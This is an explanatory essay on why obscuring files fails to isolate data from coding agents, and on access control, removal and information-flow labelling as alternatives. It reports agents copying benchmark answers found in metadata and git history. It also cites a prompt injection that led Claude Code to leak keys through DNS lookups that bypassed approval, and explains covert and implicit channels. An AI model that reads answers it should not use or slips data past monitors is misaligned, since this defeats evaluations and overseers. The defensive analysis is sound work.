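# Why hiding data does not isolate it from goal-directed software agents

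## Five ways to keep data from a software agent

A software agent is a language model that runs in a loop and calls tools, such as a shell or a web browser, until it marks its task as done. Programmers use agents to fix bugs, run tests and write new code, which requires broad access to files. Some of those files may contain data the agent should not use, such as passwords, customer records or the answers to a test it is taking. People often try to hide such files by not mentioning them, moving them to an unusual path, encoding them, or naming them in an ignore file (a list of paths that a program should skip). The agent can still reach the data, so the data's safety depends on the agent not finding it.

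*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a case where the agent did find the data. The researchers were testing how well agents repair old security bugs in open-source programs. Each bug came in its own container, an isolated environment with its own files. One bug was a crash in the debugger of the programming language PHP, and PHP's developers had already fixed it. The researchers kept a copy of the fix in a metadata directory in the container because the grading program needed it afterwards. They told the agent to consult that directory because it also held files the agent needed, such as build and test scripts. They also ran the agent as root, the account with full rights over the system, to avoid permission errors during builds.

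With no attacker involved, the agent made its first six tool calls to the metadata directory. It listed the contents and opened a configuration file that contained the path of the official fix. It then made edits to PHP that were textually identical to that fix.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the mechanism using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, for instance to list a directory. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the output to the prompt. The model then reads the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until it produces a final message.

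In this loop, the model never accesses the disk directly. The harness mediates every tool call (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*), so a defender can put a check there. Whatever a tool returns is added to the context, the text that the model reads at each later step, so the model can then use a path from a directory listing as easily as one the user typed.

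An agent finds its way around a code base mostly by listing and searching files, since bug reports seldom identify the faulty file. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. According to the guide, users need not specify which files to read. The agent has access to the project's files, any command the user could run, and the recent history in git, which records successive versions of a code base.

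Large collections of agent runs show that coding agents routinely explore and read files. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed the full records of 143,209 runs. In the frontier models it compared most closely, reading files made up roughly a quarter to a third of all actions. Setting Claude Opus 4.8 to its highest reasoning effort instead of its lowest raised the average run from 31.3 actions to 54.4, and exploring and reading accounted for 12.7 of the extra actions. A more diligent agent therefore also sees more of the file system. Those runs were all benchmark tasks, but ordinary use looks similar. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected 2 million tool calls from developers who had agreed to share their sessions. More than 45% were shell commands, mostly file and git operations, and runs typically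 began with reading and searching.

Agents also follow references. A reference is anything that gives the location of data, such as a path, a link, a commit identifier (the name of one saved version in git), an import or a configuration entry. Much of source code refers to other code, and nobody can understand a program without following some of those references. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) includes a transcript in which an agent tries to find out what a certain pull request (a numbered proposal to change a code base) was by searching the local git history for its number. In the tasks that *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) examined, the descriptions contained such numbers, and the git history in the container included the matching later fixes. Deleting that later history lowered one model's score by 8 percentage points. An agent in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic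 Benchmarks* (2026) found the commit that fixed a bug in the web framework Django, noted that its own copy of the code lacked the fix, and wrote an identical patch, including the comments.

### Hiding, prohibiting, refusing, removing, tracking

The PHP researchers could have kept the fix from their agent in five ways.

*Hiding* leaves the agent able to read the data and relies on it not knowing where the data is or how it is encoded. Here, it would have meant storing the fix under an unremarkable name in a distant directory and deleting its path from the configuration file. This works only if the agent sees no reference to the fix during the whole run, including any that nobody remembers writing. Once the agent has the path, it can read the fix. Security engineers have long had a rule against such designs, called the principle of open design.

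Ignore files are harder to classify because they behave differently from product to product. Docker's *Ignoring files* describes two kinds. By default, Docker's agent leaves the files named in a project's `.gitignore` out of listings and searches, but its file-reading tool still opens them on request, so they are only hidden. A second file, `.agentsignore`, also blocks the file tools from reading the files it lists, but an agent with a shell can still read them, and Docker warns that the feature "is not a sandbox". According to Cursor's *Ignore files*, the Cursor code editor blocks its built-in agent's own access to listed files, but terminal commands may still read them. In Claude Code, a file called `.claudeignore` has no effect, according to Anthropic.

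A *stated boundary* is a prohibition given to the agent in words, which nothing outside the model enforces. For example, the prompt in *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a test of memory systems for coding agents, forbids all git commands except `git status` and two narrow uses of `git diff`. It also forbids looking directly into the git directory or reading the target project from package caches, other checkouts or source archives. For the PHP bug, the boundary could have been one sentence, "Do not open the official patch." A stated boundary works if the model still has it in context, interprets it as intended, and complies. The instruction can drop out of context because a harness shortens long conversations, and Anthropic acknowledges that early instructions can get lost in the process. If an agent learns where the data is and does not comply, nothing stops it from reading the data. The prohibition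 may even reveal the location, since it is hard to forbid a file without naming it.

With *access control*, a check outside the model allows or refuses each attempt to read or write a resource. The fix would have belonged to a different user account, and the operating system would have refused the agent's account access to it. Even an agent that knows the exact path gets an error message. Le and colleagues recommend running the agent without root rights, but they add that read access to the wrong directory was enough for the leak, even without root. The check may also not cover every way of reading a file. In Claude Code, rules that deny reading a path apply to the built-in file tools and to the file commands that the harness recognises in the shell, but Anthropic says they do not apply to a script that opens files itself. For such scripts, the company refers users to its sandbox, which the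 operating system enforces on every process the agent starts. By default, however, sandboxed commands can read the whole computer except for certain denied directories, so a fix elsewhere in the container would remain readable until somebody denied access to its directory.

*Removal* keeps the data out of every environment the agent can reach. Le and colleagues used it as the other half of their remedy. A launch script now copies only the permitted inputs to a separate place before the agent starts, and the full metadata directory exists only in the grader's container. In its own evaluations, Cursor deletes the git history before a run, starts a new history with a single commit, and restores the original for scoring. An agent that learns the data's old path will find nothing there. Removal fails when someone overlooks a copy. In the containers that *Claw-SWE-Bench* examined, the preparation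 code for non-Python projects had removed the link to the online repository but left the local history, including the fixes. The PHP configuration file also contained the fix's commit identifier and the web address of the bug report, so an agent with internet access could have downloaded the fix. Removal also does not affect what a model memorised about a public project during training.

*Information-flow control* attaches labels to data, copies them to anything derived from it, and checks them before a result is used or sent out. The agent may open the file containing the fix, but the file's label spreads to the agent's context and then to its edits, and a check refuses the patch when the agent tries to submit it. Knowing where the file is does not help the agent, because the design already assumes it may read the file. The protection depends on correct labels, a sound rule for combining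 them, and a check at every sink. A sink is any place where data has an effect or leaves the system, such as an answer submission or a network request. Labels are hard to track through the model because it processes all its input together. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, several universities and other organisations, identifies tracing separate sources through a model as an open research problem.

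### Three aims

These measures meet different needs, and much confusion comes from choosing one before deciding what to prevent. The first need is to stop the agent from ever seeing the data. The PHP test required this, and it is usually the right requirement for held-out data, meaning answers or records that an agent must not use in a given task. The second is to let the agent see the data but stop it from passing the data on. For example, an agent that adapts an unpublished security fix to an older version of a program needs to read the fix but must not paste it into a public bug tracker. The third is to let the agent see the data but keep the data from influencing a particular result. Suppose the PHP agent had to write its own repair and also report how that repair differs from the official one. It would need the official fix for the report, but the repair would have to be independent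 of it. To test for independence, one can replace the official fix with some other text and check that the repair stays the same, apart from chance variation.

| | Never see the data | See it, not pass it on | See it, not let it shape a given result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Fails once a reference turns up | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Stated boundary | Rests on compliance | Rests on compliance | Rests on compliance, which is hard to verify |
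| Access control | Suitable if it covers every route | Partial: can close whole exits, such as the network | Only by refusing the read |
| Removal | The most dependable choice | Defeats the purpose | Only by splitting the work into separate runs |
| Information-flow control | Possible, but more than the aim needs | Suitable | Suitable in principle, hard to do finely |

Permission to read data is separate from permission to send it. Zhou and Zhang's (2026) survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, gives the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. If the assistant sends the records to an outside service instead of processing them locally, it discloses them to another party, even though it was allowed to read them. An ordinary access check on the records does not catch this. A check on the network connection might, but only by blocking all outgoing traffic,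 including harmless traffic. Labels on the data let a system block the records and allow the rest.

When a result must be independent of the official fix, splitting the job into two runs is often simpler than using labels. The first run writes the repair in an environment without the fix, and a later run receives both and writes the comparison. This applies removal to only half of the job. It works when the two parts can be fully separated and the repair is final before the second run begins. Otherwise the defender has to track the fix's influence within a single context, and a cautious tracker will mark everything the model writes after reading the fix, including the parts that don't depend on it.

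### Goal pressure and prompt injection

An agent is goal-directed to the extent that it keeps working towards a finished task and tries another route when one fails. The term describes behaviour and implies nothing about wishes or intentions. Much of this behaviour comes from the agent loop itself, which adds each refusal to the context the model uses to produce its next output. When a user of Claude Code rejects an action and adds a comment, the harness passes the comment to the model as the reason for the rejection, and the agent keeps working. Zhou and Zhang attribute the difficulty of authorising agents to the same behaviour, since the user states a goal and the agent chooses the operations and revises them as it learns more.

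A defender therefore gains little by closing one route while another stays open. Le and colleagues found that web search and the git history both led to the official fixes, and that disabling only one of them was not enough. In one run, the bug report mentioned that the fault was a recurrence of an earlier, numbered issue. The agent searched the history for that number, found a commit with the needed change, and followed it almost line for line. The researchers call the search "not malicious" and observe that a human developer would have done the same. That seems right for this run, where the clue came with the task, but it would be harder to defend if the agent had first read an explicit prohibition.

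In these runs, the protected data would help to finish the task, so ordinary work tends to lead the agent towards it. We can call this *goal pressure*. In prompt injection, by contrast, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a document, and the model acts on them as if they came from the user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks on agents. In one of them, text planted in a code file led Claude Code to read secret keys from a project's settings and send them out inside domain-name lookups. The harness asked for human approval before many network commands, but not before the one that carried the keys.

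This distinction determines which defences can help. The PHP container contained no planted instructions, so a filter that looks for them would have found nothing, and a model trained to ignore them would still have gone looking for its build scripts. An access check on the file works the same way whatever the agent's reason for trying to open it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, and that the security requirements hold whether a forbidden action results from manipulation, error or a misaligned objective. The argument is sound, but the paper's case studies concentrate on outside attackers, so they cannot show how often goal pressure alone leads an agent to data it should not have.

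## The theoretical case against relying on hiding

The rule against relying on hiding comes from nineteenth-century military cryptography. Armies encoded messages with printed dictionaries, and an enemy who captured a dictionary could read them. In *La cryptographie militaire*, an article published in January 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a better system. One was that the system should not need secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without harm. Another was that officers could memorise the key and change it at will. Only the key had to stay secret; the enemy could know the tables, dictionaries and machines. Kerckhoffs argued that even without traitors, a secret system carried by too many people might be lost to the enemy in any engagement.

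Kerckhoffs also wanted ciphers that nobody could break in practice. Some experts thought this too strict, arguing that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. Kerckhoffs answered that many messages stay sensitive for longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it, and that an enemy who has broken one message can read every other message in the same key. People who hide a file from an agent often reason as those experts did, expecting the agent to finish its task before it finds the file. But the file usually outlasts the run, and if one agent writes the path into a project note, the next agent has it from the start.

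Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) gave the rule a mathematical form. Shannon defined a secrecy system as a set of reversible transformations, one for each key, and assumed that the enemy knows the whole set and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender chose. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because users must expect the enemy to find out their system eventually. A system with only one key provides no secrecy, since the enemy can apply the inverse transformation. Base64, a public method of writing any file as letters, digits and a few symbols, is such a system. Shannon counted uncertainty about the method as part of the key, so if an agent cannot tell which of eight common encodings was used, that uncertainty adds only three bits, and the agent can try all eight.

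His results do not cover hidden files, though, so they cannot be used to estimate how long a file will go unnoticed. He set aside "concealment systems" such as invisible ink, which hide the existence of a message from the enemy, as "primarily a psychological problem".

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's classic 1975 tutorial, sets out three principles that apply to hidden files. Open design means that protection mechanisms "should not depend on the ignorance of potential attackers" but on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard. Hiding breaks this rule by definition. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, so an ignore file that restricts the agent's file reader but not its shell does not meet this requirement. Least privilege means that each program has only the rights its job requires, but the PHP agent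 ran as root.

A fourth principle, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. Ignore files do the opposite, because the agent may read whatever the list omits. If someone leaves a needed file off a list of permitted files, the agent gets an error and somebody soon corrects the list, whereas leaving a secret file off an ignore list causes no error, so the mistake can go unnoticed for years.

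Saltzer and Schroeder also refused to count features that only prevent mistakes as protection. Many commercial systems of their day had such features but no real barrier against a determined user. The features might ensure that any breach was probably deliberate, but in their view this was not security. Ignore files are much like these features, except that an agent can read an ignored file during ordinary exploration, without intending a breach. Saltzer and Schroeder described their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and accepted that outside a computer's own mechanisms "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences" can provide some of the protection.

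### Files, references and reachability

The objection to hiding becomes more exact if we draw the agent's environment as a graph. Each file, directory, commit or web page is a node. An arrow runs from A to B if reading A gives the agent the location of B. The agent starts with the few locations in its prompt. At each step it opens a node it can locate and gets the location of every node that the opened node points to.

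Suppose an agent has to repair a failing test in a small project. The expected outputs for the final grading are in a folder with a meaningless name, far from the project, and neither the prompt nor the README mentions it. The agent opens the README to learn how to run the tests and finds that the settings are in a configuration file. When the tests stop with an error about a missing setting, the agent opens that file. It contains the path of the hidden folder, because the grading program has to load the expected outputs from there. The agent lists the folder and sees a file named after the failing test, having followed two references, each for an ordinary reason.

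If a program uses some data, something must give it the data's location. Whoever hid the folder could therefore leave its path out of the README but not out of the PHP configuration file. A defender can move the reference to a machine the agent cannot reach, but this relies on removing the reference to the data rather than on hiding.

Directories add many more arrows, since listing one gives the location of everything in it. An agent that starts at the top of an ordinary file system can reach any file its permissions allow. Putting a file at an odd path therefore makes the route to it longer but does not block it.

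The graph also shows why hiding is hard to maintain. To be sure the agent cannot reach a hidden file, a defender would have to inspect every node the agent can reach, including files that colleagues, build tools and the agent itself have yet to write. With access control or removal, a new reference does not expose the file, provided that the access check covers every route to it or that removal left no copy.

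The theoretical claim is therefore only that hiding gives no bound on the risk of discovery that still holds if the search runs longer. A defender may be right that an agent will not find a folder in twenty steps and still have no assurance about two thousand. Agents may still miss some hidden items, because runs usually end as soon as the agent judges its task done, and some references are in places no task requires them to look. A working access check, by contrast, blocks the thousandth attempt to open a file for the same reason as the first. This guarantee covers only reading the file. Ensuring that the secret does not affect anything others observe requires a stronger property called noninterference.

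### The arithmetic of a longer search

A simple formula gives a feel for how the risk grows. Suppose that each file the agent reads has probability p of containing a reference to the hidden folder, independently of the other files. A single file contains no reference with probability 1 − p, and k files all contain none with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of meeting at least one reference is then

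1 − (1 − p)^k.

The table assumes p = 0.5%, or one file in 200, for illustration. The last column shows the results if the defender finds and deletes half of the references.

| Files read | Chance at p = 0.5% | Chance at p = 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 200 | 63% | 39% |
| 600 | 95% | 78% |

At p = 0.5%, the chance exceeds 50% after 139 files. To keep it below 1%, the agent would have to stop after two. Deleting half of the references is worth doing, but it only allows a search about twice as long at the same risk.

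Judging by the benchmark runs that Badertdinov and Golubev analysed, a thorough run would open slightly fewer than twenty files one at a time. But agents also search by text, and one search command can scan thousands of files and return every line that contains a given word. If the reference contains that word, the agent can find it as if it had read the whole project. Repeated runs also cover more files, since ten runs that each read a different set of twenty will read 200 in total.

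The formula assumes independence, which real projects rarely satisfy. References cluster. If they come in blocks of ten neighbouring files, and the agent always reads whole blocks, then 200 files count as only 20 independent draws and the chance drops from 63% back to 9.5%. In a small project, the formula instead underestimates the chance, because the agent does not usually read the same file twice. With ten references among 2,000 files, a random 200 files include at least one reference about 65% of the time, and reading all 2,000 makes finding one certain.

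Relevance probably matters more than either effect. Agents open files that seem relevant to the task, and references to data that would help with the task tend to be in those same files. An agent repairing a test reads test settings early, so in the example above p was close to 1 for the second file it opened. For an unrelated payroll record, p might be close to zero in every file the agent has reason to read.

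The agent also may not follow every reference it meets. If it follows one in five, again independently, p falls to 0.1% and the chance after 200 files is about 18%. A defender who counts on the agent not following references is relying on its behaviour, much as they would with a stated boundary.

### Keys and locations

Passwords and encryption keys also protect data only while the other side does not know them. *Security by Obscurity*, a short essay from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, argues that the rule against security by obscurity means being careful about which secrets to rely on, not avoiding secrets altogether. Keys are better secrets than methods for two reasons. People can use different keys in different places, which limits the damage when one leaks. And if a computer generates the key at random, the defender can calculate how hard it is to guess.

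A random 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion guesses a second, trying them all would take around 10^22 years. A longer search is more likely to find the key, but the defender can calculate the odds. After 10^18 guesses, the chance of success is still only about 3 in 10^21. Nobody can calculate the odds that an agent will find an unusual file path, because they depend on what other people have written in other files.

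The faster an attacker can guess, the longer the key has to be. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possible values. It might be adequate against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second can try them all in under half a second.

A random name or key does not protect a file if the agent can look it up. If a defender gives a file a random 128-bit name, an agent that can list the directory can read the name there. On Unix-like systems, however, an administrator can let an account open files in a directory without letting it list them. The random name then works as a password, because the agent has to supply it and cannot see it. The root account normally bypasses this restriction. Encryption has the same weakness if the defender stores the key in a script next to the encrypted file, because the key is then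 only hidden.

The owner of a leaked key can also issue a new one and cancel the old one, although this does nothing for data that somebody has already read. Kerckhoffs considered a changeable key essential but warned against counting on the key being changed during a long campaign. The warning still applies to a password shared by a dozen services, since somebody has to notice the leak and then update the password on every service.

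### Links that grant access

Capability URLs are a harder case. These web addresses contain a long random string and open a resource for anyone who has them, such as a document shared with "anyone with the link" or the link in a password-reset email. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to the object named on it. In the systems they described, the machine protects the tickets, so a program cannot make one out of ordinary data. A capability URL lacks this protection. It is a password capability, a ticket that is just a number too long to guess, and anyone who copies the number has access.

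Whether such a link controls access to the data or only hides it depends on how an agent might get the link. It works as access control against guessing, because the server refuses any request without the right string. But it only hides the data if the agent can read a place where someone has written the link down. People paste links into chats, tickets and documentation, and web servers often record the addresses that visitors request. Reading logs is a normal part of debugging. Once the link appears in a log that the agent can read, its 128 random bits no longer protect the data.

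In the graph, a new capability URL has no arrows pointing to it, and every copy adds one. The remedies limit how long the copies work or make them insufficient for access. Saltzer and Schroeder mention passwords that work only once or expire after a certain date, for places where someone might watch the user type, and links can work the same way. Requiring a login as well is more thorough, because the link then gives only the location and the account check determines who can read the data. A link that expires within an hour is a reasonable way to pass a file to a colleague, but a permanent link is a poor way to protect test answers for months in an environment whose logs the agent reads.

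### The case for obscurity

Obscurity makes a search harder, and some security experts think the slogan "no security through obscurity" has been taken too far. CERIAS, a computer-security centre at Purdue University, published a defence of obscurity by a researcher who accepted some of the blame for spreading the slogan. The researcher argued that secrecy adds to an opponent's work, and that a flaw no potential attacker has found is not yet a realised vulnerability. For a hidden folder, the added work comes from having fewer references to it or a longer route to it. This helps against an agent on a short run, but only experiments can show how much it helps with current models.

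In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, a law professor and former White House privacy official, examined the conflict between the slogan "there is no security through obscurity" and the wartime warning that "loose lips sink ships". He proposed judging a disclosure by how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Publishing the code of widely used software can improve the defence because outsiders find faults, while attackers could have learned much of it anyway by probing. Publishing a military secret mostly helps the enemy. The path of a hidden folder is closer to the military secret, since giving it to the agent does nothing for the defence. Leaving the path unmentioned is therefore sensible, and Kerckhoffs's principle allows it as long as security does not depend on it.

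*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft, argues that secrecy works best when the attack is a first attempt, the attacker learns little from it, and the attacker cannot pass on what they learn. Its example is a pit covered with leaves, which may well catch a first intruder, but anyone who survives or watches will walk around it next time. These conditions also apply to an agent doing an honest task, because they concern how it searches rather than its motive.

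Hidden defences mostly fail against an agent within a single run. An intruder who falls into a hidden pit is out of action, while an agent that opens the wrong file has lost only one tool call. Swire imagined a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. Trying to get in would be rash with only one copy of the program, but an attacker with many copies can test each way in turn. An agent can usually keep trying like this too, unless the harness ends the run at the first forbidden attempt. It also learns from each attempt, because the harness adds the result to the context. Even an error can help, because "permission denied" often confirms that a file exists, while "no such file" rules the path out.

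Hiding data works better across separate runs than within a single run, because a new run normally starts with an empty context, without what earlier agents found. That changes if the agents share a memory file or if one of them leaves the path to the data in a commit message. It also changes if a developer trains a model on repeated runs in the same environment and rewards the successful ones, since the model may then learn where to look.

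Swire also interviewed network-security experts and reported that knowledge of attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow a script they do not understand and get stuck when a step fails. It would be unwise to expect coding agents to get stuck in the same way, since people use them because they can read an error message and try something else.

He also suggested changing the defence at random. For example, moving the hidden folder before every run would make old notes about its location useless. But some program still needs to find the folder, so someone has to update the configuration entry after each move, and the agent can read the new entry as easily as the old one.

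Secrecy is easier to justify for monitoring. An intruder who finds a hidden pit knows where it is from then on, but can walk past a hidden camera many times and learn nothing. Swire therefore treated surveillance as an exception. The same reasoning applies to a harness that records tool calls outside the agent's environment, so there is little reason to describe such monitoring in the prompt. That advantage is lost if the harness saves its records in a folder the agent can read.

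A more ambitious idea is to give obscurity a mathematical basis. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) argues that attackers have limited logical and programming powers, whereas cryptography usually assumes limits only on their computing power. It proposes "one-way programming", by analogy with computations that are easy to do and hard to reverse, but presents this as a possibility, not a working method. Even if it worked, it would protect the logic of a program, not a file of test answers, which an agent can read without reversing any logic.

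Anyone who relies on obscurity temporarily has to estimate how long it will last. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, argued that the amount an attacker learns from each attempt is harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and that defenders who underestimate it make bad decisions, such as assuming "that'll take them weeks to figure out". Swire agreed in a comment that the estimate is often hard. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar point in 1975 about mechanisms that attackers defeat by searching for errors rather than by systematic guessing. With agents, the estimate also goes out of date whenever someone changes the model or its settings, because raising the reasoning effort alone can make runs much longer.

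## The theory of enforced information flow

An access check determines whether an agent may read a file, but does not control what the agent then writes into a commit, an email or a web request. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, illustrated this gap with a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on private data. The customer can limit the service to the files it needs, but the service has to read its input to do its work and could then pass that input to its owner. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak generally leaves the customer no evidence that the service misbehaved. Lampson called preventing such leaks the *confinement problem*. He wanted a solution that would hold for any program, even if some programs stopped working as a result.

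Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious. The service could remember the data until its owner next called it, write the data to a file the owner can read, or send a message. Other leaks are less obvious. If the service sends its owner a copy of the customer's bill, it can encode data in the amount. If the system refuses to open a file that another program is using, the service can hold a file open or leave it closed, and a second program learns one bit by trying to open it. The service can also vary how heavily it uses the disk while another program measures how much the machine slows down. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, meaning one that was never intended to carry information.

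The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which a confined program may not call any other program. Lampson rejected this as impractical, since even opening a file involves calling the operating system. He proposed instead that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well. For an agent, this means the scripts it writes and the subagents it starts must run under the same restrictions, while the operating system and the software that enforces the restrictions must be trustworthy.

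### Levels and containers

In March 1973, Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began a series of reports on a mathematical model of computer security. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, later restated the model in more familiar notation. Every user has a clearance and every file a classification, such as unclassified or secret, and x ≥ y means that level x is at least as high as level y. The first rule is ordinary access control:

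u may read n only if clearance(u) ≥ classification(n).

A program that obeys this rule can still copy a secret file into an unclassified one. Bell and LaPadula therefore added what they called the star property. Each program runs at a current level no higher than its clearance, and unless it belongs to a small trusted group, it must satisfy two more conditions:

u may read n only if current level(u) ≥ classification(n);

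u may write n only if classification(n) ≥ current level(u).

Together these conditions ensure that every file the program can change has a classification at least as high as every file it can read. An agent running at the secret level could read a project's public README but not correct a typo in it. The rule is strict because it ignores what the program does between reading and writing. As Bell and LaPadula put it, the model protects "information containers rather than … the information itself".

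### Lattices and joins

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) extended this idea from military levels to labels of almost any kind. The model needs a set of labels, a relation that determines which flows are allowed, and an operation for combining labels. In current notation, ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that information labelled ℓ₁ may flow to a place labelled ℓ₂. The combined label ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, called the *join*, is the least restrictive label to which both ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ may flow. A *lattice* is a set of labels in which every pair has a join and a most restrictive label that may flow to both labels in the pair.

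Labels can be sets of permitted readers. Information may then flow only to places with the same readers or fewer, so the join of two labels is the intersection of their reader sets:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

The label {C} would also be safe for the combined data, but it would exclude B for no reason.

Denning derived the rules from consistency. If a program may copy a to b and b to c, forbidding it to copy a directly to c achieves nothing, because it can do so in two steps. The flow relation must therefore be transitive, so if each step respects the relation, any sequence of steps does too. This means a monitor can check an agent's tool calls one at a time without separately analyzing the whole run, even if the run has two thousand calls.

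The model also assumes that the join depends only on the labels of the inputs, not on the operation that combines them. A summary, a translation and a Base64 copy of a file all carry the file's label. Decoding the copy therefore does not change where its contents may go.

A plain reader set does not record who may change it. In 1997, Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov proposed decentralised labels, in which each owner of data keeps a separate list of permitted readers and can loosen only that list. Suppose A owns one file and D another, and each allows B and C to read it. Owners can read their own data, so the reader sets are {A, B, C} and {B, C, D}, and only B and C can read data derived from both files. If A lets everyone read the first file, D can read the derived data too, but the public still cannot, because D's restriction still applies.

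### Noninterference

Judging whether labels work requires a definition of what they should achieve. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) provides the standard one. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

To write this in symbols, let w be any sequence of commands, each paired with the user who issued it. Let P(w) be the same sequence with all the commands of group G deleted, and let view(u, w) be what user u sees after the sequence. Group G does not interfere with group G′ if

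view(u, w) = view(u, P(w)) for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

Goguen and Meseguer gave the example of a file that does not exist at the start. If the commands for creating, changing and deleting it do not interfere with a user, the system must always report to that user that the file does not exist, whatever other people have done with it. A "permission denied" error would break this rule by revealing that the file exists.

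For programs that process secret data, researchers usually compare two runs. Let p be the public input and s and s′ two possible secrets. The program satisfies noninterference if

view(p, s) = view(p, s′) for all p, s and s′,

where view is everything a public observer can see. In words, two runs that differ only in their secret inputs must look the same to that observer. The program may read the secret and compute with it, as long as none of this affects the public result. Agents usually choose their words partly at random, so for them the definition has to compare the probabilities of the possible results rather than single results.

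Swapping the official PHP fix for some other text tests for noninterference. Getting the same results with both texts would not prove it, because the definition covers every possible secret and a tester can try only a few. To prove noninterference, a defender needs an argument about the mechanism, such as a proof that the labels track every flow.

### A worked trace

Suppose B asks an agent to compare a budget with a staffing plan. A, B and C may read the budget, and B, C and D may read the plan. A monitor outside the model keeps a label for the agent's context that consists of an integrity label and a set of readers. The integrity label is T if everything in the context comes from trusted sources and U otherwise. Information may flow from T to U but not back, so their join, T ⊔ U, is U. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), which presents a command shell with label tracking, and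 *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) use the same reader sets to explain joins.

The monitor lets data leave only if every recipient is in the context's reader set, and it allows a consequential action, such as deleting a file, only if the context is labelled T.

| Step | What the agent tries | Context label afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
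| 1 | Receive B's request, which contains nothing private | (T, everyone) | Allowed |
| 2 | Read the budget | (T, {A, B, C}) | Allowed |
| 3 | Read the staffing plan | (T, {B, C}) | Allowed |
| 4 | Email the comparison to C | (T, {B, C}) | Allowed, since C is a permitted reader |
| 5 | Email the comparison to D | (T, {B, C}) | Refused, since D may not read the budget |
| 6 | Post the comparison on a public site | (T, {B, C}) | Refused, since most readers would be outside {B, C} |
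| 7 | Open a web page that B saved earlier | (U, {B, C}) | Allowed |
| 8 | Delete last year's budget | (U, {B, C}) | Refused, since the context is no longer trusted |
| 9 | Email the comparison to C again | (U, {B, C}) | Allowed |

Access control alone would have allowed step 5, because the agent acts for B, who may read both files and send email to D. Denning described the advantage of flow control as separating the right to access information from the right to pass it on.

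The web page in step 7 had to be a saved copy. By then the monitor would have refused to fetch a page from a public site, because a request can carry data in its address. Kim and colleagues likewise count every web request as sending data, even one that only asks for a page. They cite agents from OpenAI that had permission only to read the web but still wrote to a public wiki.

The monitor refuses step 8 whether or not the page contained malicious instructions, because it cannot detect whether the page influenced the agent's decision. It allows step 9 because C may read the data. The page could still have influenced the wording of that email, so a defender who considers messages to colleagues consequential should require a trusted context for them too.

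If the agent saves the comparison, the new file takes the label of the agent's context. A can read the budget but not this file, because the file may reveal something about staffing.

### Explicit and implicit flows

Copying a secret into an email is an *explicit flow*. Information can also get out through a choice that depends on the secret, which is an *implicit flow*. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, illustrate this with a program in which the secret x is either 0 or 1:

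`y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0`

If x is 0, the program sets y to 0. If x is 1, the second assignment does not run and y keeps the value 1. Either way y ends up equal to x, even though the program only assigns constants and never copies x. An agent could do the same by reading a private file that says "yes" or "no" and creating an empty public file only if the answer is "yes". Anyone who sees that the public file is missing learns that the answer was "no".

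An action that does not happen is hard to label. Denning discusses a program by J. S. Fenton that defeats the simplest form of run-time tracking, in which a variable's label changes only when the program assigns to it:

`b := false; c := false; if not a then c := true; if not c then b := true`

Here the variable a is secret, and b and c start with public labels. Any assignment inside a branch takes the label of the branch's condition.

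| Secret a | c after the first test | b after the second test |
|---|---|---|
| true | false, labelled public | true, labelled public |
| false | true, labelled secret | false, labelled public |

In both cases, b ends up with the secret value and a public label. The tracker marks c when the first assignment runs but not when the program skips it, although skipping it reveals just as much about the secret.

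Denning showed that the same leak can occur between two processes, so it matters for teams of agents. One agent reads the secret and, depending on the secret, either creates a shared file or does not. A second agent, with a clean context, checks whether the file exists and then writes a public message. If there is no file, nothing carries the first agent's label to the second, and the message goes out as public.

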